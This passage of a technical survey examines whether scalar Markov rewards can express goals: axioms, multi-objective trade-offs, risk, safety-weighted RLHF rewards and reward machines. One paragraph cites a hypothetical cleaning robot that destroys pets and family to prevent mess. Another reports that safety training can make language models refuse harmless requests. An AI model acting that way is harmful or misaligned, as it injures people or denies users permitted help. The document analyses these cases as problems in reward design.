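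One remedy is to add the missing fact to the observation, as with castling in chess. If the observation includes whether the person has already had chocolate, the first chocolate can earn 3 and later ones 1, while a banana always earns 2. With no discounting, these rewards reproduce the preferences. Bowling and colleagues allow for such cases by letting a designer's record of events contain more than the agent observes. The more a goal depends on the past, the more this record must contain, up to the whole history in the worst case.

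### What the axioms imply about discounting

In the theorem, the preferences determine both the reward and the discount, which need not be the same at every step. According to Bowling and colleagues, Silviu Pitis had already argued in 2019 that a fixed discount cannot capture all the preferences one might consider rational, and he gave axioms under which the discount may vary with the state and action.

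Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result from a simpler condition. Their *memorylessness* axiom requires that A ≽ B exactly when t·A ≽ t·B, so the past never changes the ranking of possible futures. The chocolate eater violates this axiom. Together with the first four axioms, memorylessness yields a reward for each step and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. This multiplier can be greater than 1, unlike the discount in Bowling and colleagues' theorem.

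Suppose a quiz contestant can either take a single point or play a card that doubles all later points. If the game is about to end, the contestant should take the point, because the card earns nothing by itself. If a 10-point question is still to come, playing the card is better, because it leads to 20 points instead of 11. Either choice leaves the ranking of later questions the same, so memorylessness holds, but a plain sum of rewards cannot represent the score unless the state records whether the card was played. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that a plain sum requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Additivity implies that joining a better first part to a better second part always gives a better whole, and the card breaks that rule.

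*Path-obliviousness* is an even stronger axiom. It applies when only the starting point and the result matter, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in figure skating. The utility of a history is then φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ on states. With no discounting, Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus for guiding learning has the same form.

Some human preferences about time are inconsistent with any fixed discount factor. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days would rather take the $100 immediately than wait another day for the $110. With a fixed daily discount factor γ, waiting the extra day is worthwhile whenever 110γ exceeds 100. This condition is the same on both dates, so the preference would not reverse. Their results do not specifically cover hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists use to model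 such reversals.

### Values that resist comparison

The theorem shifts the dispute from rewards to its axioms, and critics have first challenged completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) suggests that happiness and justice may have no common measure, and perhaps neither do a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The paper cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, for whom a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length.

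Being unable to compare two options is different from liking them equally. Someone who likes two jobs equally will take whichever one adds £100 to the salary. But someone who can't compare a career in music with one in law may be just as undecided after the law firm adds £100. Assigning utilities to the careers can't represent this indecision. If the utilities were equal, the extra £100 would make the person prefer law, and if they were unequal, the person would have preferred one career from the start.

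Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and note that Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. A designer can also avoid the problem by choosing a reward that ranks the two options somehow, since the agent has to do something. But that reward contains a comparison the designer never made. The objection therefore holds against the claim about *all* goals, but reward is still usable wherever an arbitrary ranking would do no harm. Abel, who also co-authored the theorem, and his colleagues consider "dogma" too harsh a name for a hypothesis meant to organise thinking about goals. They ask researchers to notice what they give up when they write a reward and to be open to other ways of expressing goals.

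In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that living things fall outside the theorem, which they do not dispute. They say that an organism's ultimate goal is to persist and reproduce, and that evolution meets this goal in ways nobody can rank. Grass, for example, is not better or worse than grasshoppers. They conclude that completeness fails. They add that needs such as warmth or food act as limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximise, and that a goal such as gathering food within a fixed budget of risk can violate independence.

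The argument about limits draws on a result that Bowling and colleagues accept. The argument about grass is weaker, because the fact that nobody can rank two species does not show that any single organism has incomplete preferences. A pass-or-fail standard such as survival also gives a complete ranking, in which every way of surviving ties for first place. A reward of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying would represent that ranking.

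### Risk

Of the axioms, independence conflicts most openly with how people choose. Abel and colleagues cite a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In its usual form, people first choose between a certain £1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. Next, they choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, and many of the same people take the chance of £5 million.

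Both choices contain the same decision. In each, the two options have an 89% chance of giving the same result, which is £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. In the remaining 11% of cases, one option gives £1 million and the other gives a ten-in-eleven chance of £5 million. Independence requires people to ignore the shared part, so anyone who takes the certain £1 million in the first choice should also take the 11% chance of £1 million in the second.

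Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from how they pursue them. This distinction resolves the paradox if the usual choices are mistakes. But if a person sees this breakdown and still stands by both choices, no expected utility can represent their preferences, and neither can any reward, however much history it depends on.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss a goal that penalises variance. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while adding the opposite of the first number always gives exactly 1. If the score is the average minus λ times the variance, the second policy is better when λ exceeds 2. That policy requires remembering the first number, so they attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding the number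 to the state. This makes the right policy optimal, but it cannot reproduce the whole ranking, because a variance penalty also violates independence. At λ = 4, a guaranteed 1 is better than a guaranteed 0, but a fair coin toss between 1 and 0 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is worse than a guaranteed 0.

### Is the hypothesis trivial?

A different criticism is that the hypothesis is too easy to satisfy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that any fixed policy that picks one action in each state is optimal for some reward. The designer gives +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 when it does not. If a goal is a desired behaviour of this kind, the hypothesis is true, but the reward does not help a designer who does not already know that behaviour.

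Such a reward can also badly misrank every policy except the best one. Over 100 steps, a driving agent whose only wrong move is to crash into a wall on the last step scores 98, while an agent that takes three harmless detours scores 94. Bowling and colleagues rule out such trivial rewards by requiring the reward to reproduce the full ranking of policies. They also object to defining goals as behaviour at all, because that reduces an intelligent agent's computation to carrying out instructions. Even if a goal is defined as a set of acceptable policies, there are some sets for which no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal.

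### Is "reward is enough" too vague?

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) makes a similar complaint about the 2021 article, calling its thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objecting that the article repeats assertions instead of giving specific evidence. Another published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, argues that one number cannot adequately represent several objectives.

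Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, lends some support to the charge of vagueness with the example of innovators. He argues that the typical innovator can expect a negligible reward, or even a slight loss. One can still describe innovators as maximising reward by counting a sense of calling or personal fulfilment as reward, but then the theory would fit any behaviour after the fact and no longer predict who will innovate.

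Glukhov also returns to the kitchen robot. A robot that maximises cleanliness might destroy the utensils, the pets and the family to prevent any future mess. Someone has to supply outside constraints to stop it, and he concludes that the intelligence in those constraints does not come from the reward. The example is less damaging to the thesis than it looks, because the robot would lack the goal its designers had in mind but would still need perception, memory and motor control, abilities that Silver and his co-authors expected the reward to produce.

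Sutton himself makes the claim narrower. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview by Stephen Hanson, he says that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". An agent still needs a model of the world and good learning methods, and the theory is that reward specifies the problem well enough to drive the creation of the model. He also adopts McCarthy's definition and treats reward as the modern way to formulate a goal, so that a general ability to maximise reward counts as intelligence "almost by definition". This makes the thesis clearer, but it also makes much of it a matter of definition. Experiments can still test whether particular rewards, in particular environments, lead known learning methods to develop the abilities on the list.

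Hanson suggests that this view resembles behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Sutton answers that reinforcement learning studies the algorithms inside the mind, which behaviourists would not discuss. Glukhov disputes this contrast because even radical behaviourists accepted that organisms have internal states and denied only that those states play a primary role. Sutton responds to the worry that the idea demeans people by saying that people are also collections of atoms and have got used to it. He thinks humans may be very complicated reward maximisers in a very complicated world.

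### Rewards as a notation

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) suggest that treating rewards as a notation clarifies much of this debate. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. In their terms, rewards and the rules for combining them are *syntax*, and the *semantics*, or meaning, is a preference over policies. Doubling every reward changes the symbols but not the meaning. Abel and Ho see Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus in the same way, since it changes the rewards but not the best policy. Changing the rule for adding up rewards can change the meaning even when the rewards stay the same. In the earlier example, 5 points now is the better option with a discount factor of 0.7, but the stream of single points is better with 0.9.

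On this view, the five axioms describe what one notation can express, and other notations express different things and require different amounts of computation. Abel and Ho compare several. Much of the appeal of Markov rewards is that they support dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. Temporal logic also supports dynamic programming, and it can state requirements about the order of events, such as visiting one place before another. Lexicographic goals, which satisfy one criterion fully before considering the next, also express more than Markov rewards, but they do not support dynamic programming. Despite these differences, Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that concerns experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation, though the relation need not satisfy the five axioms.

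## One number for several objectives

Bowling and colleagues' axioms apply to a designer who already has a single ranking of possible outcomes, but most designers start with several separate scores. The designer of a self-driving car, for example, wants short journeys, low energy use and few injuries. Each is easy enough to score by itself, but a reward has to combine them into one number.

A *multi-objective MDP* is an MDP with k reward functions instead of one. Each policy π then has k expected returns, J₁(π) to J_k(π), and the designer needs a rule for ranking policies by these returns. The rule might use a weighted sum, put the objectives in order of priority, or judge each policy by its lowest return.

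### Why only weighted sums work

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if any single Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a)

A rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum therefore has no Markov reward. The result holds for a fixed set of states and a fixed discount factor. Like Bowling and colleagues, Skalse and Abate require R to rank all policies correctly. They do so because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

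Let m(π) list how often, on average, policy π takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The proof uses the fact that expected return under any Markov reward is linear in m(π), since it is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. If R ranks policies using only J₁ to J_k, then two policies with the same k returns must tie under R, even if they visit different states. A linear function that stays fixed whenever k other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of those k.

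The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about a group of people who each maximise expected utility. If the group utility assigns equal value to two gambles whenever every member is indifferent between them, it must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate replaced the members' utilities with one designer's reward functions. They needed a new proof because a task can have infinitely many histories, and policies can produce only some of the possible distributions over those histories.

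### Fair on average or fair every time

Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. The rule "maximise the worse score" selects the third. With non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, a weighted sum gives that policy 4(w₁ + w₂), while the better of the other two gets 10 times the larger weight, which is at least 5(w₁ + w₂). The third policy therefore never ranks first, except in a three-way tie when both weights are zero. Weights of −1 would rank it first, but they would also reward doing badly at both objectives.

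The agent could also toss a coin at the start of each episode and follow the first policy on heads and the second on tails.

| Policy | Average scores | Worse of the two averages | Average of each episode's worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Second | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Third (4 and 4 every time) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the first two | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Skalse and Abate's version of the rule compares averages, so it now picks the coin toss, which has a higher average than the third policy on both objectives. A weighted sum still never favours the coin toss over both of the policies it mixes. All three tie if the weights are equal, and one of the two policies beats the coin toss if they are unequal.

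In each episode, though, the coin-toss policy scores nothing on one objective. If the objectives are heating and ventilation, the building is warm but stuffy on some days and well ventilated but freezing on others. A designer who wants both every day should take the lower of the two scores in each episode and average those, which favours the third policy.

The two rules also differ in whether any reward can express them. The average of each episode's worse score is an expected utility. If the state records both running totals, a reward equal to the smaller total at the end of the episode expresses it exactly. No reward can express the worse of the two averages, however much history the reward depends on, because that rule ranks the first two policies equally but ranks a coin toss between them above both, which violates independence.

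### Priorities and thresholds

Designers often want safety to come first, with other objectives used only to choose between equally safe policies. This is *lexical priority*, the idea behind the lexicographic goals that Abel and Ho discuss. Suppose one policy completes 99.0% of its trips safely and makes 100 deliveries, while another completes 99.1% safely and makes one delivery. Lexical priority favours the second. A weighted sum agrees only if certain safety is worth more than 99,000 deliveries. If the gap in safety were ten times smaller, certain safety would have to be worth more than 990,000.

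With finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight makes the right policy optimal, but finding that weight requires knowledge of the environment. Skalse and Abate also show that no weight reproduces the whole ranking of policies unless the objectives are trivial, equivalent or exactly opposed.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the problem to the continuity axiom. They imagine an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Continuity fails because no probability of that outcome exactly offsets a gain. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other three axioms still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers, compared lexically. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events. With a fixed discount factor, the recursion u(t·h) = r(t) + γu(h) still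 holds, with lists in place of single numbers.

Strict priority is a demanding requirement. If crashes were infinitely bad, a car should stay in the garage whenever that was even slightly safer than driving. Two policies are hardly ever equally safe, so the second objective would almost never matter. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that avoids this by allowing each objective some slack.

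The designer might instead use a less strict rule, such as maximising deliveries as long as at least 99% of trips are safe. According to Skalse and Abate, no Markov reward ranks policies this way either, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that thresholds can also pick out sets of policies that a single reward cannot. In one example, an agent alternates between two states and can choose action 1 or action 2 in each. The designer accepts only the two policies that use different actions in the two states. A Markov reward that makes both policies optimal has to make the two actions equally good in each state, so the unacceptable policies are optimal too.

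Now suppose each use of action 2 earns 1 point, with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that always uses it totals 10, one that never uses it totals 0, and one that uses it in only one of the states totals 5.3 or 4.7. Requiring a total between 2 and 8 therefore accepts all the right policies and no others. Miura proves that thresholds on enough reward functions can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy behaves just like an unacceptable one.

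### Penalties that adjust themselves

Designers usually train an agent under a constraint by subtracting a penalty from the reward and letting the algorithm adjust the penalty's size, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. Suppose a delivery van can take a fast route worth 10 points with a 10% chance of damage, or a slow route worth 4 points with no risk. If the designer allows damage on at most 5% of trips, the best policy is to take each route half the time, for an average of 7 points.

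With the penalty, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.1λ and the slow one 4. If λ is below 60, the agent always takes the fast route and breaks the constraint. If λ is above 60, it always takes the slow one and gives up 3 points per trip. At 60 the routes are worth the same, so the right mixture is optimal, but so is always driving fast. The algorithm raises λ when damage is above the limit and lowers it when damage is below the limit.

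A multiplier λ turns a constraint into a weighted sum, but the weight depends on the environment. If the fast route were worth 16 points, λ would have to be 120. The penalised reward makes the right policy optimal but doesn't rank the others correctly, so this is consistent with Skalse and Abate.

Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for language models, works this way. It trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of safety, then adjusts the language model and the multiplier together, as *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines the two approaches, using weights for some objectives and minimum scores for others. Safe RLHF and the 2026 method both include a KL penalty, which removes the tie in the van example. Each value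 of λ then has a single best policy, a tilted version of the reference model, whose rate of violations changes smoothly with λ.

### Risk

Skalse and Abate illustrate risk by comparing a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that has an even chance of earning 11 or 0. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it. Economists model caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root. Under the square root, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66, so a cautious agent takes the 5.

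Skalse and Abate prove that no second reward function has a return equal to the square root of the first one's when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, one return is just a rescaled version of the other, so maximising either one implies the same attitude to risk.

How cautious the agent should be depends on what it already has. For an agent with 100 points, taking the 5 gives a square-root utility of 10.25, while the gamble averages 10.27. The gamble is now the better choice, but a policy based only on the current state can't treat the two situations differently.

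Adding the accumulated reward to the state solves this. The reward for each step is then the increase in utility, √(total + r) − √total, so gaining 5 points is worth 2.24 to an agent that starts with nothing and 0.25 to one that has 100. With discounting, the state must also record the time. But this makes the state larger, and the agent has to learn what to do at each total.

Skalse and Abate concede that no extra record is needed in environments where each state can be reached in only one way, because the state then determines the total. But they object that writing a reward that relies on this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would be wrong in a different one. This objection doesn't apply to accumulated reward, since an agent can keep a running total in any environment.

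### What the agent could have done

Some instructions are about what an agent is able to do. "Always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back, even if it never uses it. Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks and give them a reward R(s, a, P), which takes the transition probabilities P as an extra input.

In any one environment, an ordinary reward can do the same job. If a building has one door that locks behind the robot, the designer can penalise going through it. But that penalty may be wrong in another building, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward is right in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on P. The designer would have to list separately, for each environment, the states with no way back. This defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to specify a task for environments nobody has mapped.

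A modal task can also be safer, because an agent that learns in a simulator to avoid states where danger is close has some margin if the simulator underestimates the risks. Skalse and Abate sketch a method, which they have not implemented, in which the agent learns a second value function for returning to the start, and the reward for its main task shrinks towards zero wherever that value is low. The method still produces a single number at each step. Modal tasks therefore show that the number may need to depend on more than the present state and action, but they are not an argument for having several numbers.

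### Does a scalar suffice?

*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a workshop version of this work by Skalse and Abate, concluded that these three classes of task disprove Sutton's hypothesis. That conclusion is too strong for cautious agents, because a reward can express their goals if the state is enlarged, and Bowling and colleagues had allowed for a designer who keeps a richer record than the agent does. The conclusion is right about rules such as maximising the worse average, if one accepts that a reasonable goal may violate independence.

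In "Reward is enough", Silver and his co-authors claimed that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a set of specialised cases that a solution to the general problem would cover. In "Scalar reward is not enough", Peter Vamplew and his co-authors argue that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of length one. A method for lists therefore also handles single rewards, but a method for single rewards does not handle lists. They add that weighted sums can never favour some of the best available compromises, such as (4, 4) in the example without the coin, and that no scalar can represent lexical priority.

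They also point out that animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain, and that the value the brain assigns to food rises with hunger. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the chocolate and the banana, a scalar reward can be higher for the same meal when the animal is hungry if the state includes hunger.

Their argument about changing priorities is better. Suppose an agent learns two policies, which score (10, 0) and (0, 10) on two objectives weighted 0.9 and 0.1. If it has kept the separate scores, it can switch policies as soon as the weights are reversed. An agent that received only the combined rewards, 9 and 1, can't work out what the policies would earn under the new weights. Separate scores also let people see which trade-off led to a bad decision. Neither advantage depends on whether a scalar reward exists in principle.

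Defenders of a single number can answer that an agent eventually has to choose, and that any consistent choice trades the objectives off somehow. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a list of rewards still needs a way to decide. But deciding only requires a ranking of policies. The rule "maximise the worse average" provides one by giving each policy a single number, and that number is not an expected sum of rewards.

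Giving up Markov rewards also has drawbacks. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable to optimise in general. Many of the others can each express some task that competing ones cannot.

### Helpfulness, safety and correctness in language models

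These conflicts are common in language models. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that aggressive safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, while training for helpfulness can make it less safe.

When a whole response counts as one action, developers can make its reward any function of that response's scores, including a non-linear one. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers rankings based on each objective's average.

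OpenAI used this freedom for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

r = h · s

Here h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy. An answer that clearly or severely violates the policy has s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. If h and s were added instead, making a dangerous answer more useful would still raise its reward. A refusal can score well on h if it gives a reason and suggests safe alternatives.

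The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness within safety constraints, but the product is not a strict constraint, because between the extremes a gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small violation. A fully compliant overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 scores 0.6, while a more detailed answer that slightly breaks the policy, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7, scores 0.63.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. They compared it with training to refuse, using two models that otherwise had the same training. The new approach was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. They also report that its responses were more helpful and its failures less severe. These are OpenAI's own results, graded partly by a language model, and the comparison changed more than the formula,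 so they don't show that a product works better than a weighted sum.

For rewards that a program can check, the usual practice is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, shows that this can lose information about how much better one response is than another. With two responses and two pass-or-fail checks, if one response passes neither check and the other passes one, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the other passes both, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals. *GDPO* instead normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

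Adding rewards before normalising them has other drawbacks. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, points out that whichever reward varies most can dominate the total, whatever weights the designer intended. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that responses with the same total get the same advantage even if they earned it in different ways. But normalising each reward separately makes the exchange rate between objectives vary from prompt to prompt, so training no longer maximises any fixed weighted sum. With equal weights, a point on a check that one response in 16 passes counts about twice as much as a point on a check that half of them pass.

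Liu and colleagues also tested whether weights can set priorities. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with one reward for a right answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, because the length reward was so much easier to earn that training still favoured it. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly reduced its influence.

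Giving the length reward only to right answers worked better. If the two rewards are simply added with equal weights, a short wrong answer earns 1 point, as much as a long right one. With the condition, wrong answers earn 0, long right answers 1 and short right answers 2. The table gives results on the 2024 AIME competition.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
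| Rewards added, then normalised | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Rewards normalised separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Added, length reward for right answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Normalised separately, length reward for right answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last method shortened responses without reducing accuracy. The last two rows differ by 4.4 percentage points, little more than one of the competition's 30 problems, and on easier mathematics tests the methods often scored within a point of each other. Length is a simpler objective than safety. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the idea of a primary objective to training that puts safety first and helpfulness second.

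The condition on the length reward gives correctness strict priority over brevity in individual responses, so any right answer scores higher than any wrong one. This priority doesn't hold when policies are compared by average reward. A model that is right half the time and always brief averages 1 point, the same as a model that is always right but always too long.

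## Rewards that depend only on the present state

In an MDP, the reward r(s, a) can depend only on the current state and action. Even a designer with a single objective therefore cannot reward an action based on earlier events unless the state records them.

The Markov property makes separate demands on transitions and rewards. For transitions, the earlier history must not change the odds of what comes next:

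P(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Under the Markov assumption, any two histories that end in the same state and action must earn the same reward at that step. The assumption places a similar condition on state transitions. Dewidar and Umili (2025) point out in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* that a task can break either condition or both.

Suppose a robot must fetch a key and then open a door, and its state is its position in the building. If the door needs the key, the robot's position does not determine whether the door will open, so the transitions are not Markov. If the door opens without the key, but the designer still wants the robot to bring it, position is enough to predict every movement, and only the reward depends on the past. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) call the Markov reward the key assumption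 of reinforcement learning, and observe that it fails in many practical tasks when the state is described in the most natural way.

### Three meanings of "task"

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* examines which tasks a Markov reward can express in a given environment. It considers three definitions of a task, since the answer could depend on the definition.

| The task is | A reward expresses it if |
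|---|---|
| a set of acceptable policies | all of them have the highest expected return and every other policy has a lower one |
| an ordering of policies | their expected returns follow that ordering |
| an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) | their discounted returns follow that ordering |

An ordering of trajectories can express an instruction such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get halfway within twenty". Both kinds of ordering may leave some pairs unranked. The paper proves that under each definition, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. It assumes a finite environment and deterministic policies, and measures returns from a fixed starting state.

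One small example proves all three cases. It is the task that Miura expressed with thresholds, in which an agent alternates between two states and should use a different action in each. Call the states left and right, with the agent starting on the left. Actions 1 and 2 earn x₁ and x₂ on the left, and y₁ and y₂ on the right. A policy that takes action i on the left and action j on the right has a return of

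V(i, j) = xᵢ + γyⱼ + γ²xᵢ + γ³yⱼ + … = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

It follows that

V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

because each side contains all four rewards once, with the same weights. The acceptable policies are on the left-hand side. If both of them beat both of the others, the left-hand side would be larger, so no choice of rewards works. The same sum rules out an ordering of policies that puts these two on top, and two-step trajectories behave in the same way. The task also breaks temporal γ-indifference, Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, since the first action reverses which second action is better.

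Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not help either, because whether an action is optimal in one state never depends on which of several optimal actions the agent takes in other states.

Some tasks can be expressed only if the acceptable policies are allowed to have different returns. Suppose the designer rejects only the policy that always takes action 2. By the equation above, if the other three policies have equal returns, the rejected policy must have the same return. But if the three only need higher returns than the rejected policy, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 is enough.

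The paper's most intuitive example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always moving left, always moving right, always moving up and always moving down. If the agent may start in any cell, each of these policies can visit every cell, so a reward that makes all four optimal must make every direction optimal everywhere. Aimless wandering is then optimal too. The example is less convincing if the starting cell is known and movements are reliable, because an agent in the same row to the right of the start must have been moving right. A reward can then favour straight lines, although it still cannot distinguish policies that differ only in cells the agent never visits. Adding the last direction to the state solves the problem in general, but it multiplies the number of states by about four.

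### Testing whether a task has a reward

If an environment is finite and its transition probabilities are known, a computer can decide whether a suitable reward exists. The test uses the same linearity as Skalse and Abate's proof. Because each policy's visits to states and actions are known, the designer's requirements become linear equations and inequalities in the rewards. Linear programming can then find rewards that satisfy them, or show that none exist.

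For a set of acceptable policies, the program requires every policy in the set to have the same return and to exceed the return of certain other policies by at least ε. It finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, those rewards express the task. Otherwise, the task has no Markov reward. In the two-state example, adding the requirements gives V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) ≥ V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) + 2ε. The two sums of values are equal, so ε cannot be positive.

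The program needs to compare the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any unacceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state. The optimal policy is acceptable, so the series must include a neighbour at least as good as the policy it started from. An acceptable policy that beats every neighbour therefore beats every unacceptable policy. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but two acceptable ones have at most 16 neighbours between them. The method runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any value. Limiting them to a finite list of values makes a version of the problem NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

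*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* used the test to see how common inexpressible tasks are. Most environments had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. It varied six features, including the number of states, the randomness of the transitions and the number of acceptable policies, and tested 200 random sets of policies at each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no Markov reward. The share of tasks with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more different, and was higher under the looser standard. The paper notes that these trends may not hold in other environments. Random sets of policies are also a poor guide to the tasks people want done, which usually have some pattern.

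A second experiment used the program's output to train an agent. The agent moved around a small grid with a goal and a fire, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways. The designer accepted two policies, both very cautious near the fire, and an agent trained on the computed reward quickly learned one of them. The usual reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour. But the designer had to list the acceptable policies first, and designers usually don't know which policies those are.

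The paper also proves that a task may have a reward that works in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. In its example, the agent should take action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so the right policy ends up in A. In the second environment, the effects are swapped, so the right policy ends up in B. A reward that depends only on the state must therefore favour A in the first environment and B in the second.

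This proof covers less than the theorem suggests. Rewarding the two correct state-action pairs directly would work in both environments, and the paper only conjectures that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on state-action pairs. Skalse and Abate's modal tasks are such cases.

### Adding memory with a reward machine

A designer can often repair a non-Markov reward by adding a small memory to the state. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, do this with a finite set of machine states and rules for moving between them. A labelling function detects events in the environment, and each event determines the reward and the next machine state. For "fetch the key, then open the door", two working states are enough:

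| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | robot reaches the door | 0 | No key |
| No key | robot reaches the key | 0 | Has key |
| Has key | robot reaches the door | 1 | Finished |

The reward depends on both position and machine state, and on nothing else. Treating this pair as the state gives an ordinary MDP, which any standard algorithm can solve.

The policy, like the reward, must depend on the memory. A robot might start in cell 3 of a five-cell corridor, with the key in cell 1 and the door in cell 5. A deterministic policy based on position alone cannot go left for the key and then come back through the same cells. If the policy also uses the machine state, the robot can act differently in cell 4 depending on whether it has the key. With the key, it is one step from the door, and the value of the cell is 1. Without the key, it must walk three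 steps to the key and four to the door, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the value is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

Knowing the machine's rules also speeds up learning. When the robot reaches the door without the key, Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm also calculates the reward the robot would have earned with the key, and updates the values for both cases. They prove that this method still leads to an optimal policy when the values fit in a table.

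The main drawback is a larger state space. If a robot has to collect ten items in any order, the machine must record which ones it has, and that takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 machine states. On a grid of 25 cells, the combined MDP has 25,600 states. A finite machine also can't count without limit, so it can't express a reward that depends on exactly how often the agent has visited a place if that number has no upper bound. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) adds stored variables that make such counting possible, but the resulting machine can have infinitely many states.

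Someone also has to supply the machine and the labelling function, since a camera image does not come with the label "key". Dewidar and Umili trained a network to learn both the machine and the labelling function from experience in small navigation tasks. It generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, which compress the history without an explicit machine, but Dewidar and Umili still had to specify how many kinds of event there were. Corazza and colleagues explain that when rewards are noisy, ordinary methods for learning a machine from experience either find none that fits or build a huge one that fits the noise. They propose machines whose outputs are probability distributions.

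### When the state is the whole text

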